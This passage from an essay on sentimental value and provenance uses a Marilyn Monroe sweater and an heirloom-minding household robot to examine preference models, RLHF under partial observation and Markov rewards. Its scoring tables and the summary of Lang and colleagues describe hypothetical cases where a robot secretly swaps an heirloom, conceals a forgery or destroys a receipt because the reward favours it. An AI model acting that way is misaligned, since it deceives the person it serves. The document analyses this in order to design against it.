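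Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Alternatively, people may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but must be indifferent between them unless the difference makes it rational to prefer one. Broome thinks these rules come to much the same thing. Both require deciding which differences matter, and his test is whether they affect how good the outcome is. If staying home really would be cowardly, for example, that difference matters because it makes staying home worse.

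Filipović objects that the test soon gives unclear answers. Suppose Maurice doesn't mind being a coward, but would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly is enough to make staying home a different outcome, it is hard to see why Herb's feelings about Fiat wouldn't also be enough to make his outcome different. The sweater's owner has no stronger case than Herb if all she can say is that the original feels different.

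Filipović suggests giving up the finer descriptions of outcomes and accepting that transitivity does not hold in every domain. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz allows that it may sometimes be convenient to define "utility" over material goods only and change the rule for expected utility instead, though he regrets that both projects go by the same name. Neither option works well for the sweater. A new rule for handling risk doesn't help, because choosing between a known original and a known duplicate involves no risk. Giving up transitivity seems drastic when adding one fact about the past to the description of the outcomes removes the inconsistency.

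Broome wants to know which preferences are rational. To find out what a preference is about, we only need to tell a difference the owner cares about from one she has made up as an excuse. She does care who wore the sweater, even if she is foolish to. James Dreier, whose proposal Filipović also reviews, appeals to preferences between options that nobody could actually offer. We could ask the owner whether it would matter to her if Monroe had never worn this sweater and everything else were the same. Nobody can offer her that choice, since the past is fixed, but she can answer the question. Herb could probably give a confident answer about Fiat too, and it would tell us what he cares about, though it would not make him reasonable.

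### Valuing a thing for its relations

By Broome's own test, Monroe's sweater and its duplicate are different outcomes only if a past wearer can make a sweater better. Philosophers in the tradition of G. E. Moore would find this hard to accept. Moore held that what a thing is worth in itself depends only on what it is like in itself, so an exact duplicate must be worth just as much in itself. On this view, Monroe's sweater could be better only as a means to something else.

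Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, separates two questions that philosophers had often treated as one: whether people value a thing for its own sake or as a means, and whether its value comes from the thing itself or from somewhere else. One of her examples is a mink coat, which people want for its own sake although its value comes from elsewhere. They would not exchange it for a plastic parka that kept them warmer, yet nobody would care about coats if people did not feel the cold.

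*Rethinking intrinsic value* (Kagan, 1998) gives an example closer to the sweater, the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Kagan suggests that the pen is now valuable as an end because of that past use. "The world is richer for the existence of the pen," he writes, and destroying it would make the world worse. A pen from the same box that Lincoln never picked up would presumably not have this value, however similar it was.

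In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2000) discuss a dress that is valuable just because it belonged to Princess Diana. They consider the objection that the dress is only a means to what we want, which is a connection with someone we admire. They answer that wanting the connection may explain how we came to value the dress without being what we value it for. They compare the dress to a wilderness that is valuable because people have left it untouched, and that we would go on valuing even if we could never visit it.

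This answer relies mostly on a claim about what it is like to idolize someone, but the wilderness example suggests a thought experiment. Suppose Monroe's sweater lies in a vault that nobody will ever open, and a fire breaks out nearby. Someone who would pay to put the fire out can't be hoping to wear the sweater, sell it or hold it and feel close to Monroe. She might still be paying for the satisfaction of having saved it, but not for any feeling that comes from having it.

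Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also think Korsgaard conflates two meanings of "the source of value". The position of the pieces makes a chess move legal, but only because people have agreed on the rules. Likewise, a fan values the sweater for having been Monroe's. People's love of her films may be what makes that history matter, but the fan doesn't value the sweater for that love. A speculator does value it for the fact that other people love Monroe.

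### The sweater or Monroe

Other philosophers reply that the value is not in the sweater. W. D. Ross held that only facts can be good in themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), he would say that the fact that an object with a certain role or history exists is good, and that the object has value only through its relation to that fact. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that this gets the explanation backwards, because if the dress's existence is good, that is because the dress is good. They also doubt that anyone can say whether the good fact is that the dress exists, that it goes on existing, or only that nobody deliberately destroys it. Philosophers have not settled the matter.

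The dispute matters for sweaters because the choice of fact makes a difference to what the owner wants. "She wants Monroe's sweater" could mean that she wants to own it, to wear it, or just for it to survive. If moths got into her closet and only a museum could save the sweater, an owner who mainly wanted it to survive would give it to the museum.

In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker traces the value of a dress Diana owned to Diana herself. If she had been a villain, the dress would not have the same value, so its value depends on the value of her life and actions. Tucker argues that a thing whose value depends on the value of something else cannot be valuable for its own sake. One could object that the dress's value depends only partly on the value of Diana's life and actions. Tucker replies that a knife's usefulness also depends only partly on the value of its results, because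 it also depends on the blade, and usefulness is not value for its own sake.

Newman and colleagues' participants wanted a moral person's belongings much more than an immoral person's, so people's valuations do depend on the owner's character. But Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen already accept that the dress gets its value from the importance of something else, and deny only that we must therefore want it as a means. Tucker agrees with them on this point. He says the dress has sentimental value, meaning roughly that it can stir the feelings of people who care about Diana.

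If the owner believes that a duplicate is Monroe's sweater, it will stir the same feelings, so on this proposal it seems to have the same sentimental value for her. Tucker could avoid this awkward result by insisting that the feelings must rest on a real connection with Monroe, but then the connection matters in a way that the feelings do not explain.

Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, describes a case that fits the sweater better. Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, not as a means to it or for the ring's own sake. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) similarly accepts that we can value a memento for its connection to someone, and not as a means, but treats it as a further question whether the memento itself is what we ultimately care about. The owner could likewise value the sweater for Monroe's sake. A duplicate still wouldn't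 satisfy her, just as a copy of the ring wouldn't satisfy Rudolph.

### A deceived owner

Philosophers of mind disagree about what makes a thought or a wish about one thing rather than another. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet exactly like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical that looks and tastes like water. Before anyone knew chemistry, a man on Earth and his double on the other planet could have had the same things going through their heads when they asked for "water". Putnam argued that they would still be asking for different liquids, because each had learned the word from the liquid on his own planet.

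If he is right, and the point applies to thoughts as well as words, then thoughts have wide content, which depends on real causal links between the thinker and the world. Narrow content depends only on what is in the thinker's head, so the two men share it.

On the wide view, the owner's wish to keep "the sweater I bought at the auction" is about the original, because she bought that one. After the burglary, the original is in the burglar's closet, so she no longer has what she wants, although she will never know it. If she wears the duplicate for thirty years, her thoughts about "my old sweater" may come to be about the duplicate, though philosophers who accept wide content disagree about how and when such a shift happens. Her wish for something that Monroe wore would still be about Monroe, and the duplicate would not satisfy it.

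The case of the forgery is simpler. She has only ever had the stranger's sweater, so "my sweater" has always meant that one. But she learned Monroe's name, directly or indirectly, from people who knew Monroe, and her wish is for something of Monroe's, so the stranger's sweater never satisfied it.

Even on the narrow view, the duplicate doesn't necessarily give her what she wants just because nothing in her head has changed. Narrow content determines what she wants, but whether she gets it depends on the world outside her head. If she wants "a sweater that the star of those films wore", the duplicate doesn't satisfy her, because no film star wore it. It gives her what she wants only if she wanted a certain feeling from the start.

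The wide and narrow views of content differ only in stranger cases. Suppose Putnam's other planet has its own Monroe, who made the same films and wore the same sweater, and someone swaps the two sweaters. On the wide view, the owner on Earth has lost what she wanted, because the woman she has been thinking about never wore the new sweater. On the narrow view, the new sweater may be just as good, since it too belonged to a star who fits everything the owner has in mind. Most owners would probably feel cheated if they learned of the swap, which suggests that they want a connection with one particular woman, however well someone else might fit the description. The narrow view can allow for this if the description includes the owner's own place in the world, as in "the star of the films I saw".

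### Wanting an essence that does not exist

The hardest case is an owner who sincerely believes that something of Monroe lives on in the wool and says that this is what she wants. If she is wrong, her preference might be for something that doesn't exist, and the original and the duplicate would then disappoint her equally. Or it might be for what prompted her belief, Monroe's having worn the sweater. In that case the original gives her what she wants, and she is mistaken only about how it does so.

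The history of science has examples of both kinds of mistake. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet, which astronomers called Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury's orbit. The disturbance was real, but Einstein explained it with his theory of gravity. The name "Vulcan" referred to nothing, not to the curvature of space that caused the disturbance. But people who thought that whales were fish were still talking about whales, and were only wrong about what kind of animal a whale is.

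The sweater's history led its owner to believe that it carries an essence, but she does not necessarily want that history. A child who treasures a letter from Santa Claus has it because her parents wrote it, but she did not want a letter from her parents and may be upset to learn that she has one. If the owner's belief works the same way, she has wanted the essence itself, which no sweater could give her.

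What the owner of Monroe's sweater expected the essence to do may be a better guide. If a golfer buys a champion's putter because he thinks it contains some of the champion's skill, its provenance can't replace the missing essence, because a true history won't improve his putting. If the sweater's owner mainly wanted a link with Monroe, the history provides one, because Monroe did wear the sweater. "Essence" may be the owner's mistaken theory of why that matters. Hedrih reports that adults generally don't expect celebrities' belongings to improve their abilities but still value them, which suggests that most owners are more like her than the golfer.

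We could also ask her to imagine that the duplicating machine copied the sweater's essence as well as its wool. If she wants only the essence, the copy should be as good to her as the original. If she still prefers the sweater that Monroe wore, its history matters to her in its own right. Gjersoe and colleagues' participants valued copies less, but nobody told them whether the machine copied essences, so either kind of preference could explain their answers.

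It would also help to know how she would react if she stopped believing in the essence. She might feel that she had paid for nothing, or she might not mind and keep the sweater. The reactions of people who never believed in essences can't show what she wanted, because they never wanted an essence. Even her own reaction would be uncertain evidence, since losing the belief might change her preference instead of revealing it. She believed that the history and the essence always came together, so she never had to choose between them, and there may be no fact about which one she wanted.

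## What a system that models human preferences would have to represent

Suppose a household robot looks after a woman's clothes, including a sweater that her grandmother wore for years and that has worn through at the elbows. The robot can mend the sweater or order a new one that nobody could tell from the mended original. The woman values the original at 100 and a copy at 10 when she knows which one she has. Ordering the copy would save work worth 9.

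To act for her, the robot needs a preference model, a system that uses a person's choices, ratings or statements to predict what they want. She might prefer the original for the feeling it gives her, its price, its provenance or an essence she believes it carries. Any scoring rule will favor some of these reasons over others, even if the designers never thought about why she prefers the original.

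### Three scoring rules

An appearance model scores a sweater only on what an inspection could show, so it gives the original and the copy the same score. If the designers fitted it to equal numbers of originals and copies, that score would be about 55. A belief model scores a sweater at 10 + 90*b*, where *b* is the owner's confidence, from 0 to 1, that her grandmother wore it. A provenance model uses 10 + 90*p*, where *p* is the probability that her grandmother actually wore it, given all the robot's evidence. The table leaves out the 9 points for saved work.

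| What the robot does | Appearance | Belief | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mends the original | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| Swaps in a copy and tells her | 55 | 10 | 10 |
| Swaps in a copy secretly | 55 | 100 | 10 |
| Washes the original | 55, or more if it looks better | 100 | 100 |
| Discovers that the sweater is a forgery and says nothing | 55 | 100 | 10 |
| Discovers that the sweater is a forgery and tells her | 55 | 10 | 10 |

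Only the provenance model leads the robot to keep the original. Under the appearance and belief models, a secret swap loses no points, so the 9 points for saved work make it the best option. The belief model also gives the robot a strong reason to keep the swap secret, because telling her loses 90 points.

The provenance model misses the effect of washing. Like the bidders who offered less for a sterilized sweater, this owner may mind the cleaning, but *p* stays the same because her grandmother did wear the sweater. To register the loss, the model would need a second fact about the past, such as whether anyone has washed the sweater since. Washing could also fade a name tape that helps identify the sweater. If the owner's confidence then fell to 0.8, the belief model would subtract 18 points, while the provenance model would subtract none as long as the robot had kept track of the sweater.

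Suppose the robot finds a receipt proving that a cousin bought the sweater after the grandmother died. The belief model favors destroying the receipt. The provenance model gives the robot no reason to hide it, and a reason to show it to the owner only if she could use the information, for example to look for the real sweater in the cousin's attic.

Most owners probably care about both the history and the feeling. We could score one owner's preferences as 10 + 60*p* + 30*b*, where *p* is 1 if the object is authentic, *b* is 1 if she believes it is, and each is otherwise 0. A secret copy then scores 40 and a known copy scores 10. Telling her about the forgery lowers the score by 30 points, even though provenance counts for twice as much as belief. Designers who want an honest robot would therefore have to make honesty a separate requirement, because giving weight to provenance does not ensure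 it.

### Why her choices do not settle it

When owners know which sweater is which, *b* equals *p*, so the belief and provenance models predict the same choices. Collecting more records of such choices wouldn't help the designers tell the two models apart.

Records of deceived owners' choices can mislead a system that learns preferences. A woman who wrongly believes that a celebrity wore her sweater will turn down $50 for it. A formula that uses her beliefs predicts this correctly, while one that uses the sweater's true history predicts that she will sell. If the system keeps whichever formula predicts best, it will represent owners as caring about the belief itself. But an owner who cares only about the sweater's true history would also turn down the money, because she can act only on what she believes. Designers need her beliefs to predict her choices, but they can't infer from this that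 the beliefs are what she wants.

Wentworth (2020) argues more generally in *The Pointers Problem* that human values depend on latent variables, which a person infers rather than observes, such as whether a stranger is happy. People want these things to be true, and don't just want to believe they are. But their behavior depends only on their estimates, so behavior alone can't show how much they value the thing itself.

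Even an owner's willingness to pay for protection may not distinguish the two models. Suppose she can store the sweater in one of two places, with a 5% chance of an undetectable swap in the first and 1% in the second. The provenance model scores the two places at 95.5 and 99.1. But if she knows the odds, her confidence that she still has the original will be 0.95 and 0.99, so the belief model gives the same scores.

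The two models differ on the choice between an original she takes for a copy and a copy she takes for the original. The belief model scores these at 10 and 100, and the provenance model at 100 and 10. For the owner who cares about both, the scores are 70 and 40, so she should be indifferent if the copy came with something else worth 30. By varying the value of that extra item, the designers could estimate how much weight she puts on each. Her answers would still be hypothetical, since nobody can arrange her beliefs like this.

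Researchers could also interview people who have discovered that a treasured object was a forgery, and ask whether they had what they wanted in the years before they found out. Hindsight might distort their answers, but they have experienced the situation themselves. The robot may only need to ask its owner whether it can ever replace her things without telling her. If she firmly said no, it would leave the sweater alone, even without knowing why she wants it.

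### Feedback from someone who cannot see the swap

Many AI systems learn from comparisons rather than purchases. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a system's behaviors, trainers fit a reward function to the comparisons, and the system learns to earn a high reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when people see only part of what the system did.

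In Lang and colleagues' model, a person sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and gives feedback based on the value she expects. Standard RLHF assumes she saw everything, so it learns how good each history looks to her. Suppose the original sweater is worth 100 to the owner and a copy is worth 10, and when she sees a gray sweater in the drawer, she is 99% sure it is the original. A kept original and a secret copy then both look worth 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10 = 99.1. She overestimates the copy by 89.1 points, and training rewards the robot for a swap that saves work. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

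Lang and colleagues also describe the opposite fault, overjustification, in which a system wastes resources on looking good. If the owner were only 50% sure that the object was the original, it would appear to be worth 55. Spending 5 points on a laboratory certificate would raise her confidence to 100% and the apparent value to 95, but the real value would fall from 100 to 95. They prove a theorem for cases where each history always produces the same observations. If standard RLHF favors a policy that is not truly optimal over one that is, the favored policy must show at least one of these two faults compared with the optimal one.

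Knowing exactly how the owner forms her beliefs may not solve the problem. Her feedback then fixes the average value of the histories she can't tell apart, but not their separate values. Here it tells the trainers that

0.99 × (value of a kept original) + 0.01 × (value of a secret copy) = 99.1.

The values 100 and 10 satisfy this equation, but so do 99.1 and 99.1, and so do 90 and 1,000. A robot that learned the last pair would replace every heirloom in the house with a copy. Her feedback about open swaps shows that a known copy is worth 10. If the trainers could assume that a copy she doesn't know about is worth the same, the original would have to be worth 100. They can't assume this, because the belief and provenance models differ on whether it is true.

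Lang and colleagues tested their ideas in a small simulation about installing software. Standard RLHF never found the best policy in the four test cases, while a version that modeled the person's limited view found it in three. The feedback in the fourth was too ambiguous. They mention mixing easily collected feedback with some harder-to-get feedback from people who can see everything. For example, an independent expert could occasionally inspect the sweater before the owner gives her rating.

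### A record of the past

A robot that learns the right values must also keep track of the facts those values depend on. Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and sometimes the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward can express some tasks.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, a robot passes through two rooms and presses a red or blue button in each. Its designer wants it to press a different color in each room and doesn't mind which comes first. The reward in the second room can't depend on what the robot did in the first. Suppose red-blue and blue-red both earn the maximum total, *M*. Together, these two sequences include each button in each room once. Red-red and blue-blue do too, so their totals must also add up to 2*M*. Neither can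 exceed *M*, so both must earn exactly *M*, and the reward can't favor pressing different colors.

A Markov reward can discourage the robot from swapping the sweater for a copy by attaching a 90-point penalty to the swap. But that penalty doesn't help with later decisions. Suppose the basement floods, and saving the sweater means letting something worth 40 points get wet. The robot should save the sweater if it is the original but not if it is a copy. If the robot's state includes only what the sweater looks like, it has to treat the two cases alike.

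The remedy is to include the relevant history in the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the limits Abel and colleagues found apply to rewards that use the same states as the environment's dynamics.

If each sweater has a tag that reads "original" or "copy", and the robot updates the tags after every swap, the reward can depend only on the present state and still give the two sweaters different values.

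Abel and colleagues concentrate on Markov rewards partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. Even if only one event could either happen or not happen to the sweater each day, there would be 2³⁶⁵ possible histories after a year. A yes-or-no tag only doubles the number of states, and ten such tags multiply it by 1,024. But someone has to decide in advance which facts to record. If the tags record who wore the sweater but not who washed it, the system will miss a loss that some owners care about.

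The tag can also be wrong, since a burglar would not update it. The robot therefore needs a probability *p* that the sweater is the original. In the example, a copy is worth 19 with the saved work, while keeping the sweater is worth 10 + 90*p*, so replacing it is better only if *p* is below 10%. Even then, the robot should try to find out more. At *p* = 5%, keeping the sweater scores 14.5 and replacing it scores 19. Checking first, and replacing it only if it isn't the original, scores 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 19 = 23.05. Checking therefore adds up to about 4 points, which probably outweighs the trouble of asking the owner where she got the sweater.

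### A world model without essences

If the owner believes that something of her grandmother lives on in the wool, the robot's model of the world may contain nothing that corresponds to what she values. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. A system's own model contains no ghosts to make happy, and adopting this person's model would lead the system to make false predictions.

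*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) proposes a way to carry a goal from an old model of the world to a new one. The method looks for the translation that lets each model best reproduce the other's predictions, then gives each new state the value of the old states it translates into. In one example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it thinks has four positions, then learns that there are five. The method matches each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and splits the new middle position about evenly between two old positions. The agent still wants to stand at the right end, which seems correct.

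The method works less well for the sweater. Suppose the owner thinks that washing removes the essence, and values her grandmother's sweater at 100 with the essence and 10 without it. The robot's model has only one state for the sweater, washed or not. Let *a* be the share of that state that the translation assigns to "has the essence". If people can only wash the sweater or leave it alone, de Blanc's measure of mismatch is −3 ln(1 − *a*) − ln *a*, which is smallest at *a* = 1/4. The sweater is then worth 32.5. If people can also fold it, the best *a* becomes 1/3 and the value rises to 40, even though folding does nothing to the essence.

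This happens because the method compares only predictions, and an undetectable essence doesn't affect anything the robot can observe. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and presents it as a starting point. He also rejects the easier solution of defining goals by what an agent perceives, because designers care about changes in the world, and perceptions are only a proxy for those changes.

A reply to Wentworth's essay suggests that a system should not use a general translation to settle such cases. People already have ways of coping when something they valued turns out not to exist, and a system could learn which of these they endorse. For the sweater, it would ask the owner what she would want if there were no essence. She may not know, but her considered answer is a better guide than the number of things people can do with a sweater.

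### Prices and ratings give different owners

How a question is asked can change a preference model as much as the scoring rule does. *Head versus heart* reports an experiment in which people imagined spending three hours alone in their room wearing a sweater that had been thoroughly laundered after a convicted murderer wore it for a day. Some participants rated the experience, some chose between this sweater and a new one, and others said how much they would pay to avoid wearing it. The table shows how many expressed no aversion.

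| Participants | Rating | Choice | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, January 1994 | 18% | not asked | 52% |
| Students, March 1994 | 23% | 11% | 57% |
| People called for jury duty, 2002 | 17% | 13% | 66% |

A system trained on the jurors' payments would represent two thirds of them as indifferent to who wore the sweater, while one trained on their choices would represent only about one in eight that way. Different people answered each version, but a smaller comparison within the same people also found an effect less often when the answers were in money. In that comparison, 32 students gave both ratings and sums of money, two months apart. In 20 of their 64 pairs of answers, only one answer showed an effect, and in 19 of those 20 it was the rating.

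Rozin and colleagues suggest that people follow a rule against paying to avoid feelings they consider irrational. The wording may also have contributed, because nobody was making participants wear the sweater and a person could reasonably object to paying for the right to refuse. A version about renting a vacation condo avoids this problem, because participants named the highest rent they would pay when an equivalent condo was available for $350. When a murderer had previously rented the condo, 38% showed no effect in the rent they would pay and 31% showed none in their ratings. When the previous guest was dying of tuberculosis, the figures were 61% and 25%. The gap between money and ratings therefore depends on the case, so designers can't correct for it with one fixed adjustment.

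The choice question is probably the best of the three for the robot, which also has to choose between two sweaters without the owner paying anything. Market prices would be the worst source. A stranger would pay very little for her grandmother's sweater, so a model trained on resale prices would miss nearly all of its value, though it might do well with Babe Ruth's jersey. But all of these studies asked about contact that people want to avoid, and nobody seems to have checked whether asking about money also hides attachment to an heirloom.

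### Whether language models share these judgments

No published study appears to have directly tested whether language models reproduce human judgments about authentic, sentimental or tainted objects, though designers might hope that models have already learned from human writing how people feel about heirlooms. In the closest study, *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 42 ownership disputes to 108 people in China and 24 configurations of language models. Each respondent divided 100 points among the rival claimants.

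The average similarity between a person's answers and a model's was 0.698 on a scale where 1 means identical, almost the same as between two people (0.700). But the models' answers were much more similar to one another (0.829). In a dispute over a tent that a couple had shared, one group of people gave the buyer about half the points and another gave the buyer all of them, while the models gave about 70. A similar compromise about heirlooms could be wrong for every owner, for example if half of them valued a perfect copy at 10, the other half valued it at 100, and a model predicted 55 for everyone.

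Ownership also depends on an object's history, so these results suggest that models can use that history when someone states it. The results do not show that the models would value an original above its duplicate.

A direct test would have to avoid famous experiments such as the cockroach in the juice, because a model could recognize the study from textbooks and give the expected answer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It used a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a group unanimously gives a wrong answer about the length of a line. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never agreed with the group when the prompt described an ordinary task. When the prompt named the experiment, the model agreed 83.3% of the time, and 39.2% of the time when invented symbols replaced the lines. Two Llama models hardly ever agreed with the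 group under either kind of prompt, so the result may not extend to other systems.

Small changes in wording are another difficulty. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that four models matched people's moral ratings of 30 familiar scenarios, but often failed to change their ratings when a few altered words changed the meaning. For example, people thought it wrong to trap stray cats but acceptable to trap rats, while the models rated both as wrong. "Her grandmother's sweater" and "a copy of her grandmother's sweater" also differ by only a few words. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

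A good test could use an invented object, such as a hat worn by the founder of a fictional town, and vary whether the hat is genuine and whether its current owner knows the truth. People and models would judge how well off the owner is in each of the four cases. The models should also have to decide whether to replace the hat, with different amounts of money at stake. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports that language models adopted a human preference for a particular currency in 37.5% of cases when doing so didn't reduce the expected payoff, but in only 17.0% when it halved the payoff. A model might similarly say that heirlooms are irreplaceable but choose to replace one when that is cheaper than mending it.

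### Whether preferences are the right target

Some critics doubt that AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) call approaches "preferentist" if they treat preferences as basic, including the view that a system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that a preference is only a ranking, with no record of why someone holds it, and that it mixes values with other influences.

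If a woman prefers an original heirloom to a copy, she may care about its provenance or about the feeling it gives her. A fuller ranking would show which matters more to her if it also included a copy she believes is the original and an original she believes is a copy. The ambiguity is therefore a stronger objection to learning from the choices people happen to make than to modeling preferences at all. Nobody can rank every possible case, though, and asking her for her reasons may be quicker, even if people are sometimes wrong about their reasons.

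*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods treat preferences as uniform and unchanging. Concern for originals varies between people and countries, and this owner may feel differently about the sweater in ten years. That favors keeping the original when the robot is unsure, because she can replace it later but can't get it back once it is gone.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues, more radically, that AI should not be aligned with aggregated human preferences and should be accurate and honest even when people would prefer flattery. On that view, the robot should tell the owner about the forgery, whatever the belief model predicts.

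This position is easier to defend for negative contagion, where satisfying a preference can hurt other people. The robot harms no one by keeping an old sweater, but three quarters of the students who rated the condo were less satisfied with it because a man dying of tuberculosis had stayed there two months earlier. A booking system that learned to maximize such ratings could end up turning sick guests away, even if it predicted everyone's preferences correctly.
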